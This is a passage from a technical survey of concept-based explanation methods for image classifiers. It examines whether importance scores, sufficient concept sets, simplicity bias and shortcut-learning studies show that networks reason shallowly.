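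Much smaller changes can also alter an explanation. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed each pixel value in a set of corgi photographs by at most 8 levels out of 255 to push their activations towards those of honeycomb textures. TCAV then rated "corgi" as important for recognising honeycombs, although the network and the honeycomb photographs hadn't changed. The same technique made stripes look unimportant for zebras, and stripe images altered for one network also lowered the score in two others. Ordinary random noise in the concept photographs shifted the scores too, which probably matters more in practice because few TCAV users face deliberate tampering.

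A concept's score can also depend on the layer where it is measured. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) prove that a concept direction in one layer can have exactly the same effect as a direction in a later layer only under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet. They then computed TCAV scores at several layers of a ResNet50, for 16 concepts and 6 classes. For 14% of the scores they compared, the concept seemed to count towards the class at some layers and against it at others, with at least a quarter of the layers on each side. In a skin-cancer classifier, the presence of a ruler in the photograph seemed to count towards "malignant" at one layer and against it at another. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the ruler, but an analyst who had looked at only one of those layers might have done so.

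### Three errors and how they distort the picture

A concept can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its answer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. One class was "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant, but TCAV gave "red" a high score because the direction for "red" partly overlapped with the direction for "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and they conclude that it was unlikely to be using red.

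This doesn't quite settle the matter, because if red shapes in the test images were also always triangles, a network could use red as a hint without ever making a mistake. Only an image like a striped red square would reveal this. But if Nicolson and colleagues are right, the score made the network look shallower than it was by suggesting that it relied on a simple, irrelevant colour. The same error can also make a network look deeper than it is, because a long list of readable concepts suggests a broad assessment of the scene even if only one of them affects the answer.

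The opposite error occurs when the network uses a concept that isn't in the vocabulary, so the scores miss it. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its network used concepts such as a ship's mast and the blaze on a dog's face, which a standard set of part labels either lacked or didn't describe finely enough. In the zebra example, leaving "mane" off the list would make a decision based on three concepts look like one based on two. Leaving off "grassland" would hide the only irrelevant concept, so stripes and mane would appear to supply 86% and 14% of the evidence, and the network would seem to rely only on features of the animal.

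An explanation may credit the wrong concept when the right one isn't on its list. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined an explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder for a linear classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. Across a common probe dataset, the median concept scored 7.6% on their measure of learnability, against 37.5% for the median scene class. They argue that an explanation can't be correct if its concepts are harder to learn than the class, since the network is supposed to recognise the concepts first. That seems too strict, because several unreliable detectors can add up to a reliable answer, but the result is still a good reason to be suspicious of such explanations. If the network responds to white tiles and "tiles" isn't on the list, an explanation that credits toilets and bathtubs makes the network seem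 to recognise complex objects when it is responding to a texture.

The third error concerns concepts that the network uses jointly. An image might contain a striped square and a plain triangle, so a network that recognises striped triangles has to check that both properties belong to the same object. TCAV gives "stripes" and "triangle" high scores, but it could do the same for a network that only checked whether each was present somewhere. A reader could therefore mistake a network that combines properties for one that checks them separately. Shapley values can cause the opposite mistake. When either of two concepts would be enough on its own, they split the credit between them, and a reader could easily conclude that the network needs both.

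### Exact contributions

At a linear last layer, there is a good reply to some of these criticisms. Suppose a method describes the activations *z* as amounts *u_i* of concept directions *v_i*, plus a remainder *r* that the concepts don't capture. The logit is then

w · z + b = Σ u_i (w · v_i) + w · r + b

Each concept's contribution to the logit is *u_i (w · v_i)*. Once the directions and amounts are fixed, this can be computed exactly, without sampling, deletion or training. The part of the logit that the concepts leave unexplained is *w · r*. Kumar and Ahuja point out that in some methods, the contributions add up to the full logit only if they include a remainder that nobody can interpret and that users never see.

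But exact contributions don't show how many concepts a decision uses. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's check has one concept per class, whose direction is the class's own weights. It reproduces every logit and implies that every decision uses only one concept, something like "zebra-ness". Splitting the same evidence into stripes, grassland and mane reproduces the logits just as exactly.

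Researchers choose how many concepts an explanation includes, often to suit the reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find listed concepts in photographs. Participants recognised about 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 and about 57% when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts. These results are a sensible reason to keep explanations short, but an explanation kept short for readers is poor evidence that the network uses few concepts.

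Parchami-Araghi and colleagues extend exact accounting to earlier layers by building a different kind of network. For a given image, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, so the contributions of the concepts at any chosen layer add up to the logit. In one example, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". But the weights depend on the image, so removing the yellow could change them and wouldn't necessarily lower the logit by 4.3%. The exactness also comes from the network's special design, so it doesn't show that scores computed on ordinary networks are accurate.

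### Concepts anchored in language

Some recent methods aim for both faithfulness and readable names without changing the network. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, language-anchored decomposition. A language model first proposes 25 short descriptions for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP then measures how well each description matches each part of an image. These measurements fill a fixed table *S*, and the method looks for the concept directions *W* that make *SWᵀ* as close as possible to the network's activations. Unlike CRAFT, this method starts with the names and then fits the directions to them.

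Akash and colleagues tested the method on 500 classes of photographs. Its deletion score, which is higher when removing the top concepts does more damage, was 0.902, compared with 0.808 for CRAFT and 0.939 for the best rival, FACE. When the method learned *S* instead of taking it from CLIP, the deletion score fell to 0.507, although the network still gave its original answers from the rebuilt activations. So the language affects which directions the method finds, as well as labeling them.

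How far this supports premise 1 depends on the tests. Akash and colleagues rely on inserting concepts, deleting them and checking the top class, and *ConEx* (2026), another method that draws on vision-language models, also reports insertion and deletion. Both of Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion therefore apply. Agreement on the top class is also weak evidence about importance, since random importances scored 97.5% on it. The percentages Akash and colleagues give for concepts in a single image measure each concept's share of the rebuilt activations, not of the logit, so a concept could have a large share and hardly affect the answer.

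The names may also be systematically wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random labelling errors mostly cancel out. After they flipped 25% of the correct concept labels, the learned concepts were still 98% accurate, but with labels from CLIP, accuracy was 56%. Their test used a different method and simple drawings, which are unlike the photographs CLIP learned from, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the type of error could. If CLIP gives the label "hull" wherever it detects water, a network that relies on water will seem to rely on hulls. Akash and colleagues argue that fitting the directions to the network's activations suppresses concepts that the network has no evidence for. That helps less when hulls and water nearly always appear together, because the activations then fit either name.

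### What is left of the first premise

Premise 1 is false as a general claim about concept-importance scores, but a narrower claim is true. When the last layer is linear, the set of concepts is stated, and the remainder is small, the contributions correctly show how much each concept raised or lowered the logit for a given image. They don't show that the concepts have the right names, or that no other set would describe the decision equally well. Deletion shows only how the network responds to one particular way of erasing a concept.

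This affects the four senses of "shallow" unequally. Claims that a network uses few concepts are affected most, because the count depends on the vocabulary and on how finely the method divides the evidence. Claims about simple concepts depend on naming the concepts correctly, since "tiles" and "toilet" lead to opposite conclusions. Claims about arrangement or irrelevant concepts depend least on premise 1, because researchers can test them without importance scores, by moving an object's parts or changing its background and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

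## Whether a few concepts are enough for a decision

A decision is shallow in the first sense if a few concepts are enough to produce it. Several experiments have found very small sets of concepts that suffice. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how the researchers erased everything else.

### Single concepts that keep the answer

Canizales and colleagues searched for sufficient and necessary sets in five classifiers: one based on CLIP, two ResNet18s and two VGG19s. Their images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. They grouped the images by how the network classified them, with all correctly classified cars in one group, for example. They then took up to 700 images per group and counted how often each set recurred.

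"Harbour" alone was sufficient for some ships, and "forest" alone for some deer. Other single concepts worked for most of a group:

| Network and class | A common sufficient set | Most common necessary set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | taxi (86% of images) | drive, plus low flight, animal, wild, hunter and farm (19%) |
| CLIP, deer | hunting (74%) | wildlife, hunting, rack and forest (24%) |
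| CLIP, frogs | reptile (94%) | reptile, insect and snail, plus low pigeon, beef and wheat (10%) |

"Low" means roughly that the image has less of the concept than an average image. "Rack" presumably refers to antlers. For cars, low "flight" was sufficient in 88% of images, more often than "taxi".

In each of the four groups that Canizales and colleagues discuss in most detail, five or fewer sets covered every image under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts also covered more images than longer sets, and the researchers take this as a reason not to search for long ones. But part of this difference is to be expected, because a five-concept set recurs in another image only if all five concepts match. Long sets would therefore cover fewer images even if the network regularly used five concepts.

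Canizales and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, label each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the class. The networks tended towards plausible sets, but many sets mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. Some of the most common concepts were bizarre. For a VGG19 looking at satellite images of farmland, "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" were each sufficient in 86% to 96% of images. These names probably don't describe what the network detects, because VGG19's activations translate poorly into CLIP's space. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the poor translation may explain VGG19's low plausibility scores.

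### What the erasure leaves in place

The results in the table come from an erasure method called Ortho. It finds the activations closest to the original ones in which every erased concept scores zero and every kept concept has its old score:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

Here *z* is the original activations, the columns of *C* are the concept directions, *Cᵀz* contains the concepts' current scores, and *t* contains their target scores. *G⁺*, the pseudoinverse of *CᵀC*, corrects for overlap between the concepts.

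This formula subtracts only mixtures of the listed concept directions. The erasure takes place in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, so a list of 300 concepts leaves at least 212 dimensions untouched. When the network still answers "ship" with "harbour" as the only listed concept kept, it also has everything about the photograph that the listed concepts don't capture. Canizales and colleagues excluded images whose answer stayed the same after the whole list was erased, so this remainder was never enough by itself. But it could have supplied most of the evidence, with "harbour" adding the rest.

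Another of their methods, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activations from a few listed concepts and discards the remainder that those concepts don't capture. A search through every set of one or two concepts found an average of 216 sufficient sets per correctly classified car with Ortho, but practically none with SPLiCE. The most common sufficient set for cars under SPLiCE had four concepts ("wagon", "continental", "golf" and "civic") and covered 17% of the images. For frogs it had five concepts and covered 2%. Farmland was an exception, since "plate" alone was sufficient for 71% of the satellite images that a ResNet18 classified correctly. For cars and frogs, though, the claim that one concept is enough holds only if the unnamed part of the image doesn't count as a concept.

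Canizales and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that adding a concept back never changes the answer. They also tested this assumption by taking common sufficient sets and adding up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The answer stayed the same in 72% of these checks for correctly classified cars, and in 53% to 99% across the groups they tested. So "taxi" may be enough when all the other listed concepts are removed, but may no longer be enough when some are added back. The researchers prove that their necessary sets don't depend on this assumption.

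Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove the concepts in some necessary sets from the photographs, for example by taking the freight off ships and replacing the sea with white, dirt or grass. Erasing these concepts from the activations had changed the answer, but 96% of the edited images kept their original class. The activations still showed the removed concepts, which Canizales and colleagues suggest the network infers from context. Alternatively, the direction named "sea" may partly measure ships. If "harbour" does too, a network that needs only "harbour" may still be recognising the ship.

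### Guaranteed sets are much larger

A stricter test lets the other concepts take any value instead of setting them to zero. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, find sets that provably pass it. They treat each activation in the layer before the logits as a concept, fix the activations in the set, and compute the worst margin that the rest could produce:

worst margin = bias + Σ over fixed concepts of (weight × activation) + Σ over other concepts of the lowest possible (weight × activation)

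If this is positive against every rival class, no change in the other activations can alter the answer. The method looks for minimal sets of this kind.

The invented zebra example shows why such sets grow. Suppose the photograph contains no saddle, but the network has a saddle concept that could lower the margin by up to 2.5. Stripes alone then no longer guarantee the answer "zebra". The set must also fix either the grassland, which raises the worst margin from −0.7 to 0.3, or the absence of a saddle.

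Hoarau and colleagues tested their method on a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds. The guaranteed sets contained an average of 354 of the network's 512 activations with the best search rule and 434 with the simplest. Several activations can encode the same concept, as Hoarau and colleagues observed, so a decision may need fewer than 354 concepts. The guarantee also covers combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. Still, the same kind of decision can appear to need one concept or most of a layer, depending on how the other concepts are allowed to vary.

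The guarantee holds only if the next layer is linear and the activations have known limits. Hoarau and colleagues set these limits with a sigmoid, a function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Many modern networks use activations with no upper limit. One could estimate limits for these networks from sample images, but the guarantee would then be only statistical.

### Small parts of the photograph

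In an earlier test of ACE's rankings, Ghorbani and colleagues altered the images themselves. They took 1,000 photographs from 100 classes and added or removed each concept's segments, starting with the most important concept. Adding the top five concepts brought the accuracy of Inception-V3, a convolutional network, to roughly 80% of its original level. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network correctly classified more than 80% of these collages for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among the network's 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

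Five ACE concepts can still cover much of an image. ACE's coarsest segments are meant to capture whole objects, so one concept may cover most of an animal.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked individual pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% were left, or about 51 pixels of a 32 by 32 image. A ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate on both the full images and the reduced ones. It did no better than guessing when given a random 5% of pixels. Four people shown images reduced by the same method classified 19.2% correctly. On the larger ImageNet photographs, an Inception v3 needed an average of about 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident.

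Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remaining pixels, and these did almost as well as networks trained on full images. They conclude that the pixels contain real patterns in the dataset that people can't see. That may be right, but the original network had access to the whole photograph when the procedure selected the pixels, so the selection itself could reveal the class. A few pixels can also convey several concepts. For example, a zebra's outline takes up few pixels but shows its legs, neck and posture.

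People can also recognise objects from small pieces, so needing only a small part of an image doesn't distinguish networks from people. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment by Ullman and colleagues (2016), who cropped or blurred photographs step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. The share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 0.71 between the smallest recognisable crop and the next, slightly smaller or blurrier one. For computer vision systems shown the same crops, it fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues inferred that people rely on precise arrangements of features that the systems didn't use. But they chose the crops by where people failed, so the systems' recognition may have dropped sharply at other crops.

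Needing only a small part of an image doesn't distinguish bad networks from good ones. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ranked pixels by their influence on the network's answer, then added them to a blank image until the network gave its original answer again. The average set of pixels needed ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to 25% for an Inception network. On the labelled images, that ConvNeXt was 89% accurate and the Inception network was 81% accurate.

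Kelly and colleagues call the networks with small sets "myopic" and suspect them of overfitting, or fitting their training images too closely. Their other, more favourable explanation fits the accuracy figures better. Mostly blank images are unlike anything in ordinary use, and a network that copes well with them will need fewer pixels to recover its answer.

Kelly and colleagues found that, within a given network, misclassified images had slightly larger sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image area. Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different images and different definitions of a sufficient set. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the same class came first. Until someone reconciles these results, the size of a sufficient set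 is a poor warning sign of a wrong answer.

### Many sets for the same image

The main objection to inferring shallow reasoning from a small sufficient set is that the same image may have hundreds of other sufficient sets. If "taxi" is enough, and so are "van" and "wheel", the network can still reach its answer without "taxi". The necessary sets for cars, deer and frogs support this objection. "Taxi" alone could preserve the answer "car", but the most common way to change that answer was to erase six concepts together.

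Hundreds of sets may reflect only a few independent pieces of evidence, because Canizales and colleagues' lists include many related words, such as "taxi", "van", "wagon" and "civic". How well other concepts back up an erased one also depends on the erasure method. LEACE, the third method they used, removes everything that would let a linear classifier detect a concept. With it, erasing "civic" alone changed the answer for 88% of the cars. This may be because "civic" and "car" nearly always occur together, so erasing one this completely also removes much of the other.

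Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, looked for redundant evidence in the image itself. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that restored at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest of the image was blurred. They then removed patches from these sets and counted how many of the partial sets still kept at least half of that confidence.

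| Network | Sufficient sets found per image | Patches per set | Partial sets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| LeViT-256 (transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network) | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Jiang and colleagues call networks like Swin-T compositional because their confidence depends on many patches jointly and falls gradually as patches are removed. LeViT-256 is closer to what they call disjunctive. Any of several small combinations of patches is enough for high confidence, but confidence drops sharply when a combination is incomplete. Kelly and colleagues object that restoring 90% of the confidence doesn't guarantee that the original class still ranks first, especially when the network's initial confidence was low. That makes individual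 sets less trustworthy, but it probably doesn't explain a 25-fold difference in partial sets between networks.

Much of the difference came from how the networks rescale their activations between layers. Each layer's activations are divided into channels, one for each pattern the layer measures across the image. Transformers tend to rescale all the channels together at each position (layer normalisation), while older convolutional networks rescale each channel separately (batch normalisation). When Jiang and colleagues switched two networks from layer to batch normalisation, the number of partial sets fell by nearly 80%, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

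They don't claim that either style is better. A compositional network may be harder to fool by altering a few local details, and a disjunctive one may give steadier answers when something blocks part of the view. But they cite earlier work in which DeiT-S was still 70% accurate after half of each image was removed at random, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. The two networks need almost the same number of patches for a confident answer, 7.7 and 7.3, so the size of their smallest sets doesn't reflect this difference.

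A small sufficient set is good evidence that a network can reach its answer without the concepts researchers erased, at least under the erasure method they used, but much weaker evidence that the network ignored those concepts in the full photograph. To judge how easily the answer would change, researchers need to know how many independent sets support it and how much they must remove to change it.

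## Whether the important concepts are the simple ones

A network could use hundreds of concepts for one decision and still be shallow in the second sense, if nearly all were colours, lines and textures. There is reason to suspect this, because training often produces networks that compute simple functions of the image, even when a more complex function would predict the labels as well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) looked for it by scoring 10,000 concepts in one network for both complexity and importance.

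### Scoring complexity

The network was a ResNet50, trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) to 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A version of CRAFT's factorisation extracted ten concepts per class from the layer just below the logits, in total almost five times as many as that layer has activations. Rebuilding the activations from these concepts left the network's answer unchanged for over 99% of images.

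All the concepts come from the end of the network, but a linear probe can read some of them much earlier than others. The complexity score is one minus the average information that probes can read across the *n* layers:

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) × Σ over layers ℓ of I_ℓ(z), where I_ℓ(z) = Var(z) × R²_ℓ

Here *z* is the amount of the concept in an image, and *R²_ℓ* is the share of the variation in *z* that a probe on layer *ℓ* accounts for. *Var(z)*, the variance of *z*, is typically around 1.

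In a hypothetical network with four layers and a variance of 1, probes for "blue sky" might reach R² values of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Their average is 0.9, so the complexity is 0.1. Probes for "whiskers" might reach 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.35 and give a complexity of 0.65.

To interpret the complexity scores, Fel, Béthune and colleagues grouped the concepts into 150 clusters and inspected 30 of them. The simple concepts included sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Trademarks, poor image quality and parts of people were in the middle, while ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers were among the most complex. The score measures only how much processing this network does before a linear probe can decode the concept, so it may not match human judgment. A person might call a watermark more complex than a curve, for example, because it contains writing.

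### Importance before and after training

Fel, Béthune and colleagues measured importance as the average size of a concept's contribution to the logit *y* (its gradient times activation), ignoring the sign:

Γ(z_i) = average over images of |z_i × ∂y/∂z_i|

The simplicity bias developed during training. After the first epoch, a concept's importance had no clear relation to its complexity. By the end, the most important concepts were mostly simple, and complex concepts tended to matter less.

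This timing helps rule out the possibility that the trend is a mathematical artifact. The complexity formula includes the variance, so a concept whose amount barely varies gets a high complexity score even if every probe predicts it perfectly. Such a concept will usually also contribute little to the logit. Because this link comes from the formulas, it should have produced the same trend after the first epoch, but it didn't.

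A second artefact, which is harder to dismiss, comes from averaging importance over images. Fel, Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a frequent concept a higher score than a rare one with the same weight. Suppose "whiskers" contributes 2.0 to the logit but appears in only 1% of photographs, while "sky" contributes 0.3 and appears in 30%. Sky then has an importance score of 0.09 and whiskers only 0.02, although whiskers contribute nearly seven times as much in any photograph that shows them. The ranking is therefore better evidence about the dataset as a whole than about how the network recognises a cat. In their appendix, Fel, Béthune and colleagues describe animal-related concepts as both relatively complex and relatively predictive, and grass and waves as playing a supporting role.

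Complex concepts also matter more together than separately. When the researchers removed concepts progressively, starting with the most complex, the network's accuracy fell noticeably. For example, if ten simple concepts each add 0.5 to a logit and a thousand complex ones each add 0.004, the simple concepts contribute 5.0 in total and the complex ones 4.0. None of the complex concepts would rank near the top, but removing all of them would reduce the logit by almost half.

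The extraction method may make complex concepts look weaker than they are. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when networks learned an easy feature and a hard one, the easy one accounted for more of the variance in the activations. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that the gap arises because a network can encode a hard feature in many different ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. A factorisation fitted to reconstruct the activations could then split one complex concept into several weak ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in the ResNet50, but it would produce the same pattern of many complex concepts that are minor individually and important together.

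### Easy cues or efficient computation

Even if the trend is real, it has two possible interpretations. The network may be relying on whatever is easy to detect, or it may have learned a quick way to compute the concepts that matter, in which case a low complexity score is a sign of skill. Similarly, a birdwatcher who once worked through a checklist may now recognize a wing bar at a glance, but the wing bar is still as relevant as before.

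Fel, Béthune and colleagues found some support for the second interpretation. During training, the average complexity of all concepts rose quickly and then levelled off, while the complexity of the most important 1% fell. They compare this to sedimentation, with important concepts settling into the earlier layers.

However, they extracted a new set of concepts at each epoch, so the top 1% early in training need not contain the same concepts as the top 1% at the end. The network may have learned to compute ears in an earlier layer, or sky may have replaced ears in the top 1%, which would be ordinary simplicity bias. The probes can also miss a concept that a layer already holds in a form they can't decode, and Fel, Béthune and colleagues say that this clearly happens early in training. Some of the apparent simplification may therefore mean only that the layers became easier to probe.

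The researchers traced the final concepts back through training, but only in the last layer. There, more complex concepts tended to become readable at later epochs, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and epoch. Showing that important concepts move to earlier layers would require following individual concepts through both layers and epochs.

There are also good reasons for a network to rely on simple concepts. When Fel, Béthune and colleagues added random noise to 2,000 images, the measured amounts of complex concepts changed more than those of simple ones. Complex concepts were also less redundant, so masking part of the layer's activations was more likely to remove them. It therefore makes sense to give some weight to the colour of an animal's fur, which may still be visible in a photograph too grainy to show its whiskers.

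Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of the bias to test whether it is useful. They measured it as a network's sensitivity to coarse patterns divided by its sensitivity to fine ones, which is different from measuring feature complexity. In a ResNet50 from CLIP, they strengthened the bias by making the nonlinear functions between layers smoother, then trained the network further on CIFAR-10. The stronger bias raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two shifted variants from 90.7% to about 92%, but lowered accuracy under a standard attack from 41% to 27%.

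### When the easier cue is less reliable

The two interpretations make different predictions when the easy cue is the worse predictor. An efficient network should then rely mainly on the harder cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this by separating a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

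They created artificial data with two cues, a core cue that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that matched it at most as often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its signal, so that it took up more of the input without carrying any more information. An ideal classifier would still use both cues to some extent, so they measured the excess:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − ideal classifier's reliance on it

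When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that cue's signal was strong enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. This bias toward the available cue was larger in deeper networks trained on the same data.

Multiplying a signal doesn't reduce its feature complexity. Hermann and colleagues came closer to varying complexity in another experiment, where they passed the core cue through several random nonlinear layers before giving it to the network. The network had to undo more processing to recover the cue, and it again relied too much on the shortcut.

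They also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer. If *a* is the strength of a cue's signal and *μ* is how far apart it places the two classes, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

a_shortcut × μ_shortcut > a_core × μ_core

*μ* is about 1.04 for a cue that matches the label 85% of the time and about 1.28 for one that matches it 90% of the time. The shortcut would need a signal only about 24% stronger to come out ahead. A purely linear network has no such bias. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but very little idea of its size.

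The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours served as the two cues. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, a ResNet18 relied on it too much, even when the circle's colour was the less predictive cue. They then used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. The networks still relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and turning the background grey each made them rely more on the bird. A ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet was less susceptible to the background but was still affected by it.

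These results favour the easy-cue interpretation, at least under the conditions Hermann and colleagues created. The distinction is hard to apply to ordinary photographs, where nobody sets availability and predictiveness by hand. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose as the shortcut correlated more closely with the label. A cue may therefore look highly available only because it is highly predictive.

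### Coarse patterns in texture tasks

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found a similar failure in real images. They expressed each image as a sum of wave patterns. The lowest frequencies are gradual changes in brightness or colour, such as shading, and the highest are fine detail. They removed one group of frequencies at a time from the training and test images and trained a new network each time.

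They define a low-frequency shortcut by two conditions. The network gets most of its accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, and removing low frequencies from the training and test images makes it more accurate on ordinary test images. The second condition matters most here because efficiency can't explain it. If a network does better without the easy cue, the images contained better evidence that it hadn't been using.

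Networks met both conditions when they classified bowel tissue, textiles and types of ground, and when they distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%. On bowel tissue, a ResNet50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. Gains reached 40% when the researchers added artificial fog, which mainly alters the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are everyday objects and animals, the gain on ordinary images was only 0.6%.

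Networks that classified galaxies and satellite images met only the first condition. They depended heavily on low frequencies, but removing these lowered their accuracy by about 1%, so the coarse patterns contained useful information. Strong reliance on simple patterns therefore doesn't by itself show that a network relies on poor features.

The texture tasks also show that very different cues can count as "simple". A fine weave is a texture, and so a simple pattern by most definitions, but it is also the cue a person would use to identify a fabric. These networks went wrong by relying on an even cruder cue.

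### Larger models and other architectures

Large pretrained models reduced the problem in some cases. Şirin and colleagues kept each model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. DINOv2, which has 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), was still up to 1.5% more accurate on ground types when they removed low frequencies, so a weaker shortcut remained. The accuracy of DINOv3, which has 840 million parameters, stayed steady when they removed the first few frequencies. So did that of Hibou-L, which was trained on tissue images. Hibou-L was 90% accurate on bowel tissue, only two points better than the much smaller ResNet50 trained without the shortcut.

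CLIP's accuracy fell sharply when Şirin and colleagues removed the low frequencies, and so did that of CONCH, a tissue model trained with text. They take this as a sign of heavy bias. But by their definition the bias isn't a shortcut, because removing the low frequencies didn't improve accuracy. The comparison with the ResNet50 is also uneven. The ResNet50 was trained on the altered images from the start, while most of CLIP was left unchanged and had probably never been trained on such images. The models differ in training as well as size, since CLIP was trained with captions and without the elaborate image alterations used for the DINO models.

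Transformers may be more biased towards coarse patterns than convolutional networks. On the measure Chang and colleagues used, a CLIP vision transformer scored 3.18 after further training on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.59 for a ResNet50.

The order in which concepts appear seems to carry over from the ResNet50 to transformers. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the neurons of four vision transformers, two of which had learned without labels or captions. Colours were the most common category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and plants were much more common. But the position of an individual concept can differ between models. "Curves" was among the most complex groups in the ResNet50, whereas *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found curve detectors in a transformer's second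 layer. The two models may detect different kinds of curve, or a concept's complexity may depend on the architecture.

None of these transformer studies compares complexity with importance. Fel, Béthune and colleagues found again on a second ResNet50 that simple concepts pass through the bypass connections largely unchanged while later blocks gradually build the complex ones. They didn't repeat the importance result, so it rests on one network, one training schedule and one kind of probe.

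The closest comparison is *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which applied a similar importance score to 32,000 concepts in DINOv2. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important concepts included one that was active everywhere except on the animal. This concept vanished when the researchers masked the animal, so it wasn't a background detector. The study didn't measure complexity, but this concept can hardly be simple, since the network has to locate the animal before it can mark everything else. A heatmap of the concept would highlight the grass around the rabbit, and an analyst could easily conclude that the network was relying on grass.

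## Whether networks use the arrangement of parts

A network is shallow in the third sense if it only adds up the concepts it detects, so that eyes, ears and fur add the same evidence for "cat" wherever they are in the image. Importance scores can't show whether a network does this, so researchers have to move the parts. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted concepts at random positions on a blank image, and the network still recognised many of the collages.

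### Three early experiments

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested VGG-19 on six black silhouettes that it could already classify, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. The researchers cut up each silhouette and rearranged the pieces, which kept most of the local outline but destroyed the overall shape. The correct label was still among the network's top five guesses for five of the six. People who saw the scrambled silhouettes for one second named 28% of them. When the researchers instead kept the overall shape and gave each outline a sawtooth edge, the correct label was in the network's top five for none of the six, while people named 92%.

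Six images are a very small sample. The sawtooth edge removed local shape, but it probably also acted as a misleading cue for fur, since several of the network's guesses were curly-haired dogs such as poodles. Scrambling did affect the network somewhat, as it gave the correct label about 2.3 times more probability on average when the silhouette was intact. Some of the human errors may reflect what people were willing to call the object. For example, one participant described the scrambled violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar".

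In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. They suggest that tools often have a distinctive local outline, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their overall proportions.

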